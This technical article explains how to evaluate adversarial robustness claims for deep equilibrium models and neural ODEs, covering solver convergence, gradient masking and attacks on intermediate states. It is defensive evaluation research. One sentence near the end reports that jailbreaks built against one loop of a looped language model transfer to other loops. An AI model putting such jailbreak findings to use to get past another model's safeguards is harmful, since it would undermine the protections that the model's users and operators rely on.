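Gradient masking can't explain that result, because it would have made the measured accuracy too high. The intermediate states offered no protection either, as the same attack reduced accuracy to 0% at every solver state from the second to the eighth, and to 2% at the first, where clean accuracy was only 38.81%.

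Accuracy under attack still depended on the choice of gradient. When Yang and colleagues repeated the attack with a gradient estimate computed alongside the forward solve, accuracy was 8.90%. With the unrolled gradient, it fell back to 0%.

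## Checking that the solver reaches the fixed point

A DEQ's exact gradient is correct only at a fixed point. If the solver stops before reaching one, an attack that uses this gradient may make no progress or push the input in the wrong direction. An evaluator should therefore check whether the solver converges before trusting any attack on a DEQ. This takes one extra evaluation of the layer per image.

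### A linear layer that overshoots

Take the layer $f(z, x) = az + x$ with $a = -1.1$. Its fixed point is $z^* = x/(1-a)$, or about $0.476x$, so the exact-gradient formula gives $+0.476$. Plain iteration never arrives there, because each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by $-1.1$. With $x = 1$ the states are 0, 1, −0.1, 1.11, −0.221, 1.243, −0.367, 1.404 and −0.545, each on the opposite side of 0.476 from the last and a little further away. After $n$ steps the state is

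$$z_n = \frac{1 - a^n}{1 - a}\,x,$$

so a network that stops after 8 steps outputs $-0.545x$, and its true derivative is $-0.545$.

Suppose the loss rises with the output. An attacker who uses the formula raises $x$ by 0.1 and expects the output to rise by 0.048. The output instead falls by 0.054, so the loss falls too, and the same happens at every further PGD step. If the network had stopped after 7 solver steps, its true derivative would have been $+1.404$ and the same attack would have worked.

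The table repeats the calculation for other values of $a$, again with $x = 1$ and 8 plain steps from zero.

| $a$ | Exact-gradient formula | True derivative after 8 steps | Relative error after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 1.992 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 10.000 | 5.695 | 0.070 |
| −0.9 | 0.526 | 0.300 | 0.590 |
| −1.1 | 0.476 | −0.545 | 1.341 |
| 1.1 | −10.000 | 11.436 | 0.158 |

At $a = 0.9$ the relative error is only 7%, yet the state is 43% short of the fixed point at 10, because a slowly converging layer takes small steps even when it is far from the fixed point. For a layer with contraction factor $L$, the distance to the fixed point can be as large as the size of $f(z,x) - z$ divided by $1 - L$, which here is $0.43/0.1 = 4.3$.

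The last row is easier to misread. The relative error is only 0.158, even though the state moves away from the fixed point at −10 and the formula has the wrong sign. With more steps, the error levels off at about 0.09 instead of going to zero. A single value below some threshold can therefore mislead, so an evaluator should plot the relative error against the step number and check that it keeps falling.

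### Measuring relative error

The relative error is the size of $f(z_n, x) - z_n$ divided by the size of $f(z_n, x)$, where $z_n$ is the state that the solver returned. At the usual starting point, $z_0 = 0$, this ratio is exactly 1 for any layer. A value near 1 at the end of the solve therefore means that, by this measure, the solver has made little or no progress.

Published tolerances and step counts give some idea of what is normal. In *On Training Implicit Models*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran 100 plain steps on a small test layer with a contraction factor of 0.9, until the relative error was below 0.00001. At that precision, the exact gradient and the gradient from backpropagating through all the steps had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Working models stop much sooner. The example settings for the software library in *TorchDEQ* (Geng and Kolter, 2023) are a tolerance of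 0.01 and at most 20 steps for the forward solver, and 0.001 and at most 30 steps for the backward one. The backward solve needs the same check as the forward solve. In the linear example with $a = -1.1$, a plain backward iteration that stops after 7 steps returns 1.404 instead of 0.476.

The library reports the relative error after each solve, and the example training loop prints its average over a batch. The evaluator should look at the whole distribution, because an average can hide a few images on which the solver fails. The attack may fail on those same images, and the evaluation would then count them as robust.

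Another test is to run the solver longer and see whether the predictions change. Geng and colleagues did something similar with trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Extra layer steps after the solver did not improve accuracy, and they concluded that the solver had fully converged. Running the solver longer tests only convergence. If the deployed network stops after 8 steps, the attack has to target the 8-step output.

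The evaluator should measure the solver's error on attacked inputs as well as clean ones, since a solver that converges on an image may fail on the attacked version. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a DEQ adversarially with an 8-step solver and found similar distributions of relative error on clean and perturbed validation images. A PGD attack also needs a valid gradient at every step, so it makes sense to record the error at each step and not just the last.

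### Measuring the spectral radius

The spectral radius of the layer's Jacobian $\partial f/\partial z$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which is $|a|$ in the linear example. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, explain why it matters for both the forward and backward solves. If it is below 1 at the fixed point, plain iteration converges in the forward solve when it starts close enough to that point, and it also converges in the backward solve. If it is above 1, both may oscillate or diverge.

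A radius above 1 is only a warning, because the fixed point can still exist and a stronger solver can still find it. Broyden's method solves the example with $a = -1.1$ in two steps, going from 0 to 1 and then to 0.476, and the exact gradient is then correct. A radius just below 1 deserves attention too, because convergence is slow and the equilibrium may be very sensitive to the input, as with $a = 0.9$.

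The Jacobian of a real network is too large to write down. In one of the ImageNet models of Bai and colleagues, it has about 198,000 rows and columns per image. They estimated its spectral radius with the power method, which starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the Jacobian, rescales it to length one and repeats. Automatic differentiation computes each product without building the full matrix, and the vector's average growth per multiplication approaches the spectral radius. When they trained a language model with too few solver steps, the Jacobian's spectral radius exploded, and the model's prediction quality collapsed shortly afterwards.

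They also found that fixed points become harder to solve for as training goes on. By the end, a DEQ can need more than three times as many iterations to reach the same tolerance. A step limit that was more than enough at the start of training may be too low for the finished model, which is the one the evaluator must measure.

### The unrolled gradient

Geng and colleagues introduced the unrolled gradient as the main version of what they call the phantom gradient. It takes four steps:

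1. Run the solver without recording its operations, and treat the state it returns, $\hat z_0$, as a constant.
2. Apply $k$ further steps, this time recording them: $\hat z_t = (1-\lambda)\,\hat z_{t-1} + \lambda f(\hat z_{t-1}, x)$.
3. Compute the loss from the last state, $\hat z_k$.
4. Backpropagate through the $k$ recorded steps to the input or the weights.

The damping factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and mixes each new state with the old one. It leaves the fixed point where it was, because if $f(z, x) = z$ the mixture is also $z$. For the linear layer the result is

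$$\lambda \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (1 - \lambda + \lambda a)^j.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ this comes to 1.525, which has the right sign but is somewhat smaller than the exact gradient of 2. Geng and colleagues prove that the unrolled gradient approaches the exact one as $k$ grows, provided the layer is contractive. A smaller $\lambda$ slows this convergence but makes the calculation more numerically stable.

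They also point out that the unrolled gradient is always the true derivative of a real computation, the last $k$ steps, whereas the exact gradient matches no forward computation unless the numerical error is zero. This difference matters when the solver has not converged.

But the last $k$ steps are only part of the network. At $a = -1.1$, with the same $k$ and $\lambda$, the unrolled gradient is 0.476, because the damped steps converge where the plain ones do not. This gradient is correct for a network that includes the damped steps in its forward pass and outputs the state after them. For a network that outputs the eighth plain state, it still has the wrong sign, and the reliable gradient comes from backpropagating through all 8 steps. Geng and Kolter's library can do this for plain iteration, and can save memory by recomputing states, at about 1.5 times the running time.

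### A DEQ that never converged

Yang and colleagues give a full-scale example of the same failure. They trained a DEQ with about 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using Broyden's method with 8 forward and 7 backward steps. The training was adversarial, using 10-step PGD with a bound of 8/255, and they used the exact gradient both to make the adversarial images and to update the weights.

The solver did not converge. Its relative error stayed above 0.75 at every state according to the paper's main text, and above 1.0 according to an appendix. Either way, the relative error was about as large at the end as at the start. The figures below are the percentages of test images that the model classified correctly.

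| Attack | With the exact gradient | With the unrolled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.24 | 78.24 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.97 | 37.07 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 80.10 | 36.39 |

Square, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 5.95%.

The model was more accurate under attack with the exact gradient than on clean images. This is possible because PGD alters every image, including those the model already misclassifies. If the gradient has the wrong sign for enough pixels, the attack lowers the loss and moves some misclassified images into the correct class. Here the attack corrected about 173 more images in every 10,000 than it caused the model to misclassify. Running 100 times as many steps made the attack slightly less effective, as one would expect if the gradient direction is bad.

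Many evaluations would not show this symptom, because some attack only the images that the model classifies correctly at first, and others keep the worst input found so far, starting with the clean one. Accuracy under attack then cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the same fault appears as an attack that barely lowers accuracy. Recording the loss at each PGD step is a more direct check. If the loss falls on many images, the gradient is wrong.

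Switching to the unrolled gradient exposed most of the problem, but an evaluator who stopped there would still have reported 37% robust accuracy. On at least 31% of the images, Square succeeded where the unrolled attack had failed. The true robust accuracy is at most 5.95%. The model's clean accuracy is also 14 points lower than that of the normally trained DEQ described earlier.

Adversarial training may have encouraged the solver's failure to converge. It favours weights on which the training attack does little damage, and non-convergence is one way to limit that damage. Yang and colleagues do not test this explanation directly.

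### Restoring convergence

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies, and two of them, more solver steps and training with the unrolled gradient, made the solver converge. The table gives accuracy at the network's final state (%) and training speed (images per second). Step counts are written as forward/backward.

| Training gradient | Steps | Clean | PGD, exact | PGD, unrolled | Square | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
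| Exact | 8/7 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 37.07 | 5.95 | 28.3 |
| Exact | 18/20 | 73.16 | 39.92 | 40.00 | 47.20 | 22.3 |
| Exact | 30/30 | 81.17 | 41.51 | 37.12 | – | 7.6 |
| Exact | 50/50 | 73.51 | 37.29 | 36.70 | – | 5.3 |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 78.03 | 48.03 | 42.67 | 45.34 | 35.4 |

With 18 forward and 20 backward steps, the two versions of PGD agree to within a tenth of a point, and both are stronger than Square, as expected when gradients are useful. Convergence made the robustness measurement more reliable, but further steps slowed training to less than a fifth of its original speed without improving robustness.

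With the unrolled gradient ($k = 5$, $\lambda = 0.5$), the relative error fell to 0.04 by the final state with only 8 forward steps. Training ran faster than in any exact-gradient setting, and accuracy under the stronger PGD attack was the highest in the table. Geng and colleagues saw a similar stabilising effect in ordinary training. They suggest that early on, while the solver still converges poorly, the unrolled steps act as a shallow network that refines the solver's rough answer. They also observed that the spectral radius of the damped layer stayed near 1 throughout training.

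Even on this model, PGD with the exact gradient overstates robust accuracy by at least 5 points. It leaves 48.03%, which is more than Square leaves. Allowing up to 20 backward steps lowered that figure by only about one point, so the backward solver was not the main cause. Some masking also remains after the forward solver converges, because neither gradient passes through that solver's earlier states.

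The remaining remedy was Jacobian regularisation, which adds a penalty on the size of the Jacobian to the training loss. Bai and colleagues penalise the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, because the square root of that sum is never smaller than the spectral radius. They estimate the sum by multiplying the Jacobian by one random vector and squaring the length of the result. The penalty worked well in ordinary training. A DEQ that needed 17 layer evaluations to reach 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 89.1% when stopped after 6, but one trained with the penalty reached 93.1% with 6. They caution that the penalty reduces the growing instability without removing its cause, and that too strong a penalty harms accuracy.

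The non-converged DEQ already had this penalty, with a weight of 0.4. Yang and colleagues raised the weight in stages up to 3.2 and kept the 8 forward and 7 backward steps.

| Penalty weight | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.24 | 82.27 | 80.64 | 78.82 | 67.34 | 66.70 |
| PGD, exact gradient | 79.97 | 71.00 | 48.71 | 62.23 | 61.77 | 65.22 |
| Square | 5.95 | 10.00 | 32.54 | 23.85 | 4.21 | 2.72 |

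The relative error stayed above 0.6 at every weight, and Square beat PGD every time. The weight of 1.2 came closest to a sound result, but a stronger penalty did worse. One plausible reason is that the penalty applies to the Jacobian at the solver's last state, which in these models is not a fixed point. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) instead applies it at a randomly chosen step of the solve, to keep the whole path stable. Yang and colleagues varied only the weight, so they did not test that variant.

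A newer design avoids the dependence on convergence. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, keep two states and update them in turn:

$$y_{n+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_n + \beta f(z_n, x), \qquad z_{n+1} = (1-\beta)\,z_n + \beta f(y_{n+1}, x).$$

Each update can be reversed with simple algebra, so the backward pass can recompute every earlier state from the last one and differentiate through all the steps without storing them. The resulting gradient is called exact because it is the derivative of the steps the network actually ran, up to rounding error. In language modelling, the reversible network did slightly better than the original DEQ with 8 layer evaluations instead of 30. An attacker would get a valid gradient from such a network whether or not it had converged. The experiments measured accuracy and efficiency, so the robustness of these networks still has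 to be tested.

### How the choice of checkpoint can favour masking

Researchers usually save several checkpoints of a model during training and report the one that does best on held-out data. Yang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ready-made 10-step PGD, with the attack using the same gradient as training. For a DEQ trained with the exact gradient, this rule can favour gradient masking, because a checkpoint whose solver has stopped converging may score higher than one that is more robust.

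Their measurements show how this could happen. In the run with a penalty weight of 3.2, the average spectral radius on held-out images rose far above 1 from the 65th checkpoint onwards, while accuracy under PGD exceeded 60%. In the run trained with the unrolled gradient and a weight of 0.4, the radius stayed at or below about 1 throughout.

The 5.95% therefore applies to the checkpoint this rule picked, and an earlier one from the same run might have been more robust. The same doubt applies to the Jacobian regularisation results, because the penalty may have preserved convergence for part of the training. Yang and colleagues left the other checkpoints for future work. A fairer procedure would first discard every checkpoint with a high relative error, then rank the rest by their lowest accuracy under several attacks, including one that uses no gradients.

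## Checking whether an ODE solver hides the gradient

A neural ODE does not have to reach a fixed point, so the convergence check for DEQs does not apply to it. An evaluator has to look at how the solver picks its steps, because many solvers choose different steps for different inputs. The most useful evidence comes from Huang and colleagues. They proposed a stabilised neural ODE as a defence, measured higher robustness than adversarial training gave, and then showed in the same paper that the result was false.

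### The skew-symmetric design

Their block carries two states, $x$ and $z$, which drive each other:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^{\top}z - \gamma x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, $\gamma$ is a small damping factor, and the output is $z$ at the end of the integration. The same weights appear in both equations with opposite signs, which makes the combined weight matrix skew-symmetric. If we drop $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ and let $W$ be a single number $w$, then $dz/dt = wx$ and $dx/dt = -wz$, and the point $(x, z)$ moves in a circle. Two trajectories that start 0.1 apart stay 0.1 apart.

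Huang and colleagues prove that the full block is Lyapunov stable for any weights, as long as $\sigma$ is strictly increasing and $\gamma$ is positive. This means that, for any chosen distance, inputs that are close enough give outputs within that distance of each other, however long the integration runs. The theorem gives no bound on how close the inputs must be, and it does not establish the convergence that SODEF aims for.

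The proof also has a gap. It shows that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts, then bounds the norm of a single state. In a linear system, this would also bound the distance between two states, because the difference of two solutions is itself a solution, but that step fails when $\sigma$ is nonlinear. The experiments also set $\gamma$ to 0, which the theorem's conditions exclude. The eigenvalues then have zero real parts, so nothing makes a disturbance die away.

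### The first results and their collapse

SONet builds every layer of a ten-layer residual network (ResNet-10) from these blocks. SOBlock uses one block as the first layer of an otherwise unchanged ResNet-10. Huang and colleagues trained both on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and compared them with a plain ResNet-10 trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. All three networks had 64 channels, and all attacks in the table had a bound of 0.031, about 8/255. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

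| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet-10 with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

The two PGD columns already gave reason to doubt SOBlock's apparent win over adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. Using fifty times as many PGD steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by half a point and SONet's by 37 points, so the 20-step attack on SONet was far from converged. It is also odd that one stable layer did better than a whole network of them, if stability was the cause.

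The attacks in the last two columns, CW and SPSA, overturn the result. CW raises the margin loss instead of the cross-entropy. SPSA uses only the model's scores and estimates a direction from random changes to the input. It is by far the weakest attack on the TRADES network, as expected of a search without gradients, but on SOBlock it succeeds on far more images than 1,000 steps of PGD. SOBlock's robust accuracy is therefore 0%, and the TRADES network, whose robust accuracy is at most 39.77%, is more robust.

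### How an adaptive solver picks its steps

Huang and colleagues blamed the solver. Their default, DOPRI5, is an adaptive method that computes each step at two orders of accuracy, fourth and fifth, and treats the difference as an estimate of its error. With $y$ and $\hat y$ for the two results, $y_0$ for the state before the step, $n$ for the number of entries in the state and $\tau$ for the tolerance,

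$$\mathrm{err} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{\tau\,(1 + \max(|y_{0,i}|, |y_i|))}\right)^2}.$$

If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it goes back and tries again. In both cases it sets the next step size from the current one, $h$, by

$$h_{\text{new}} = h \cdot \min\!\left(10,\ \max\!\left(0.9\,\mathrm{err}^{-1/5},\ 0.2\right)\right),$$

where 0.9 is a typical safety factor. An error of 2 makes the solver retry with a step 0.78 times as long. An error of 0.03 lets the next step be 1.8 times as long.

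The step sizes therefore depend on the state, and through it on the image. When an attacker changes the image, the output changes partly because the state starts elsewhere and partly because the solver takes different steps. The usual gradients leave out the effect of the different steps. The adjoint method gives the derivative of the exact solution, which has no steps. Backpropagating through the accepted steps with their sizes held constant ignores how those sizes change with the image.

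A small example shows that both can point the wrong way. A crude adaptive solver integrates $dz/dt = -1.5z$ from $t = 0$ to 1 using Euler steps. For a step of length $h$, it estimates its error as the gap between the Euler step and a more accurate Heun step, here $1.125\,h^2 z$, and it takes the longest step that keeps this gap within 0.18. Starting from $z = 1$, the first step has length 0.4 and gives $z = 0.4$. The second step covers the remaining 0.6, with an estimated error of 0.162, and gives $z = 0.04$.

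With a starting value of 1.04, the first step shrinks to 0.392 and the second grows to 0.608. Raising the starting value has therefore lowered the output, to 0.0378.

| Way of computing the gradient | Derivative at $z(0) = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method (exact solution) | +0.223 |
| Backpropagation with the steps held constant | +0.040 |
| Backpropagation including the choice of steps | −0.050 |

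An attacker who wants a larger output and trusts either of the first two rows will move the start in the wrong direction. The third row is correct, but *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (2020) points out that this route runs backwards through every attempt the solver made at each step, including the rejected ones, and that gradients may vanish or explode in such a deep chain. The paper's method treats the accepted step size as a constant.

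The tolerance in the example is very large for a state of size 1, and the solver returns 0.04 when the true answer is 0.223. With a tight tolerance, the output hardly depends on which steps the solver took, and the three derivatives agree. If step selection hides the gradient, measured robust accuracy should fall towards its true value as the tolerance tightens.

### The solver ablations

To test their explanation, Huang and colleagues trained both SOBlocks and plain neural ODEs, which lack the skew-symmetric weights, with several solvers inside a much larger residual network, WRN-34-10. Euler and RK4 took fixed steps of length 1. Bosh3 and adaptive Heun are lower-order adaptive solvers. Clean accuracy was 92 to 94% for the SOBlocks and 87 to 88% for the plain neural ODEs. The figures below are robust accuracies under PGD, in per cent.

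| Solver | Tolerance | SOBlock, 20 steps | SOBlock, 1,000 steps | Plain ODE, 20 steps | Plain ODE, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RK4 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DOPRI5 | 0.1 | 71.20 | 63.20 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
| DOPRI5 | 0.01 | 64.66 | 46.40 | 37.20 | 8.36 |
| DOPRI5 | 0.001 | 63.87 | 46.20 | 36.19 | 7.75 |
| Bosh3 | 0.1 | 66.00 | 52.84 | – | – |
| Bosh3 | 0.01 | 67.06 | 59.74 | – | – |
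| Bosh3 | 0.001 | 65.03 | 55.31 | – | – |
| Adaptive Heun | 0.1 | 61.16 | 55.84 | – | – |
| Adaptive Heun | 0.01 | 63.95 | 53.79 | – | – |
| Adaptive Heun | 0.001 | 57.68 | 45.33 | – | – |

Under PGD, every network with an adaptive solver kept some accuracy, while every network with fixed steps fell to zero. Huang and colleagues concluded that the apparent robustness came mainly from adaptive step sizes, and that a loose tolerance strengthened the effect. In slides for a 2021 talk, they explained that the solver takes different steps in different PGD iterations, which confounds the gradients.

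### Problems with the explanation

CW found an adversarial example for every image, so PGD certainly overstated SOBlock's robustness. It is much less clear whether adaptive steps were the reason.

The tolerance results fit badly with the idea that the solver hides the gradient. Tightening DOPRI5's tolerance a hundredfold should remove most of the disturbance from the solver, yet SOBlock still kept 63.87% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 46.20% under 1,000 steps. With Bosh3, accuracy was higher at a tolerance of 0.01 than at 0.1. Huang and colleagues also recorded the solver's intermediate stops during an attack on a plain neural ODE. Between the first and the thousandth PGD step, the intermediate stop at tolerance 0.1 moved from 0.262 to 0.244. At 0.01, one stop moved further, from 0.827 to 0.789. At 0.001, one moved from 0.423 to 0.409, and the solver added a stop at 0.981. The solver's steps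 therefore changed during the attack, but the loosest tolerance did not produce the largest change.

The solvers were also used in training, so each row of the ablation table is a network with different weights. An adaptive solver may have led to weights that are harder for PGD to attack, whatever solver runs at test time. The Euler row is also a weak control because a single Euler step of length 1 reduces SOBlock to an ordinary residual layer. The step returns $z(0) + \sigma(Wx(0))$, and the second equation, with its mirrored weights, never affects the output.

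The success of CW weakens the solver explanation. CW is a gradient attack that differentiates through the same DOPRI5 solver as PGD, so if adaptive steps had ruined the gradients, CW should have struggled too. It differs from PGD in using a margin loss, which avoids the saturation that can make a very confident model's cross-entropy gradient vanish. Huang and colleagues trained for 350 epochs on clean images with no weight decay, which tends to produce very confident models. They also used the margin loss for SPSA, so the success of CW and SPSA, the two attacks that broke SOBlock, doesn't show whether the problem was a bad solver gradient or a saturated loss.

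Saturation may not fully explain the results either. Fixed-step networks trained the same way fell to 0% accuracy under cross-entropy PGD, so saturation could be the full explanation only if the networks trained with adaptive solvers were much more confident than the others. That is possible, and measuring each network's confidence would settle it. Another limitation is that the CW and SPSA attacks were run on the ResNet-10 versions, while the solver comparison used WRN-34-10.

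### The solver-swap test

An evaluator can separate these causes by keeping one trained network and changing only the solver and the loss during the attack. A convenient way to change the solver is to freeze its steps:

1. Run the adaptive solver on the clean image and record the steps it accepts.
2. Build a copy of the network that always uses those steps for that image. Its output on the clean image is identical to the original's.
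3. Run PGD on the copy, backpropagating through the frozen steps.
4. Feed the resulting images to the original network, with its adaptive solver, and count the errors.

The evaluator then runs the attack on both versions with both losses. The expected results depend on what was protecting the model from ordinary PGD.

| PGD variant, scored on the original network | If adaptive steps hide the gradient | If the cross-entropy saturates | If the model is robust |
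|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive steps, cross-entropy | stays high | stays high | stays high |
| Frozen steps, cross-entropy | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Adaptive steps, margin loss | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Frozen steps, margin loss | falls | falls | stays high |

If both causes are present, only the last variant should be fully effective. The attack may also fool the frozen copy but fail on the original, as it would in the Euler example above, where changing the steps reversed the attack's effect. The evaluator then needs a gradient that includes the choice of steps, or an attack that uses no gradients.

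Replacing the adaptive solver with a very fine fixed-step one can break the model. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two synthetic datasets with a range of step sizes, then tested each one with other solvers. Models trained with steps below a critical size, which varied between datasets, had the same accuracy under a more accurate solver. With larger training steps, clean accuracy dropped sharply under the more accurate solver. The weights had adapted to the training solver's errors, and the paths of different inputs crossed, which true solutions of one equation cannot do. A network trained with DOPRI5 at tolerance 0.1 takes only about two steps in all, so its steps may well be above the critical size.

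A fine solver is still a useful substitute if its predictions match those of the original. The evaluator should compare the two image by image, on clean and attacked inputs, before using the substitute's gradients. If clean accuracy collapses after the swap, the attack is on a different model, and low accuracy under that attack is not evidence against the defence.

The test should be easy to run on SOBlock. The code that Huang and colleagues released includes ten solvers, both fixed-step and adaptive, and saves each trained network with its configuration file, which the attack scripts then load.

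### Solver tolerance as a defence

*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that adaptive step control limits the error that adversarial noise can cause, because the solver shortens its steps until two approximations agree. But that agreement concerns the numerical error of a solution from one starting state. It does not limit how far apart the solutions from two different starting states can end up, and attackers exploit that gap.

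Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, ran a test similar to a solver swap. They trained one network per dataset with DOPRI5 at a tolerance of 0.001, then attacked and tested it at five tolerances from 0.0001 to 1. Their CW attack searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that caused an error. It had a limit on iterations but not on the size of the change.

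On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on every image at every tolerance. The average change it needed grew about sixfold from the tightest tolerance to the loosest, while clean error rose only from 9.1% to 11.3%. Carrara and colleagues interpret this as added robustness, but the attack could equally have searched less effectively and missed smaller changes. The MNIST results support the second explanation. The success rate there fell from 99.7% to 69.7%, and it is a standard symptom of gradient masking when an attack with no size limit fails on 30% of images.

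They also tried attacking at one tolerance and testing at another. Of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled the network at tolerance 0.001, 66.2% returned to the correct class at tolerance 1. On MNIST the highest recovery rate was 78.3%. An attack that seeks the smallest change leaves the image only just across the decision boundary, where a slightly different computation can push it back. An attacker allowed a fixed amount of change would use all of it and move the image further across. The CW attack can also be set to require a larger margin of misclassification.

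*Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization* (Carrara, Falchi and Amato, 2021) had already introduced a detector based on this effect. It classifies each image several times at random tolerances and rejects the image if too few of the runs agree. In the 2022 experiments, which required all 20 runs to agree, the detector accepted 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 15% of adversarial ones. The attacker in this test did not know about the detector. Carrara and colleagues suggest that beating it would require a large attack budget, because a single image would have to work across a wide range of tolerances.

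The paper introducing an earlier defence, which resized and padded each image at random, also called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues bypassed that defence by optimising over those choices. The same method applies here, with the margin loss averaged over several random tolerances at each PGD step. Until someone runs this attack, the detection figures apply only to an uninformed attacker.

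### Neural ODE evaluations since SONet

The idea that neural ODEs are naturally robust has persisted after the SONet result. *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) aimed to explain this natural robustness and to increase it by limiting the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The literature summary in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) cites a 2019 comparison that found neural ODEs inherently more robust than residual networks.

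Luo and colleagues' measurements give it little support. They compared a plain ResNet-18 with a ResNet-18 followed by an ODE layer, both trained normally on CIFAR-10. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, the two kept accuracies of 52.48% and 52.79%. Their own design, Zubov-Net, which uses a learned stability function as the classifier, kept 59.94%.

All three figures are far too high. Under PGD, Zubov-Net's accuracy was almost unchanged at 59.37% when the bound doubled to 16/255, but at that bound AutoAttack left 6.84%, and Square alone, which doesn't use gradients, left 24.91%. The plain ResNet-18 showed the same pattern, keeping 51.97% under PGD at the doubled bound. A one-step attack at 8/255 left it only 39.66%, so one step was more effective than ten. Since the ResNet-18 has no ODE solver, a solver can't be the cause. Jitter, an attack whose loss rescales the class scores, reduced its accuracy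 to 18.30% at 8/255 and 6.90% at 16/255, which strongly suggests that the cross-entropy was saturated.

Luo and colleagues also varied Zubov-Net's solver, and their result is nearly the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. At 8/255, accuracy under APGD was 56.21% with ten Euler steps, 56.62% with RK4 and 58.42% with DOPRI5 at tolerance 0.001, the most precise of the three. Using fixed steps therefore lowered accuracy by only about two points. At least for this network, replacing the adaptive solver would have revealed almost none of the masking, while changing the loss would have revealed much of it.

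## Attacking the intermediate states of the solver

A DEQ can pass every convergence check and still look more robust than it is. The exact gradient depends only on the fixed point, not on the solver's earlier states. It is the correct derivative of the output if the network has converged and classifies from its final state. But some networks classify from an earlier state or a mixture of states, and an attack that uses the exact gradient then targets a different output from the one the network uses.

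### Why earlier states look more robust

Suppose a layer's state has two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and each step sets $p$ to the input $x$ and $q$ to twice the old $p$. With $x = 1$, the solver goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ to $(1,2)$ and stays there. For any $x$, it reaches the fixed point $(x, 2x)$ within two steps. If the score of the correct class is $p - q$, it equals $-x$ at the fixed point, so an attacker lowers it by raising $x$. After the first step the score is $+x$, so raising $x$ raises it. The exact gradient of the final score, $-1$, therefore has the wrong sign for the earlier state. An image changed to lower the correct-class score at the final state would raise that score in a classifier that reads the earlier state.

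Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They attacked the final state of adversarially trained DEQs with ready-made 10-step PGD, then passed each of the solver's states to the classification layer. Some earlier state was always more accurate than the final one, an effect they call robustness accumulation. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD with the unrolled gradient, for DEQs whose solvers converge. Step counts are given as forward/backward.

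| Training gradient | Steps | Final state | Most robust earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 18/20 | 40.00 | 51.07 |
| Exact | 30/30 | 37.12 | 62.74 |
| Exact | 50/50 | 36.70 | 73.93 |
| Unrolled | 8/7 | 42.67 | 51.90 |

Among the networks trained with the exact gradient, the gap widens from 11 points to 37 as the solver takes more steps. The earlier state of the 50/50 network classified 86.98% of clean images correctly, against 73.51% for the final state. Under the ready-made attack, the earlier state's robust accuracy appeared to be 73.93%, close to the best figure on RobustBench (75.28%), but an attack on an intermediate state reduced it to 12.44%.

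Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to the solver, whose path is hidden from the attack. The results also fit a simpler explanation. The images were made by attacking the final state, so classifying them from another state is like testing them on a different model. Either way, the evaluator has to attack the state used for classification.

Looped language models, which apply the same layers several times and can produce text after any pass, can have the same problem. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks built against one pass also work on others, and that the most vulnerable pass is not always the last.

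### The simultaneous adjoint

To attack an intermediate state, an evaluator needs a gradient for it. Yang and colleagues propose two. The simultaneous adjoint computes its estimate during the forward solve instead of afterwards. The exact gradient requires a vector $u$ that solves a fixed-point equation at $z^*$. The simultaneous adjoint starts from $u_0 = 0$ and improves $u$ once per solver step, with the current state $z_n$ in place of $z^*$:

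1. Measure how far $u_n$ is from solving the equation at $z_n$: $v_n = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} u_n + \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} - u_n$.
2. Correct it with the estimate of the inverse Jacobian that Broyden's method already has: $u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta B_n^{\top} v_n$.
3. Multiply by the layer's response to the input, $\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} u_n$, to get a gradient for step $n$.

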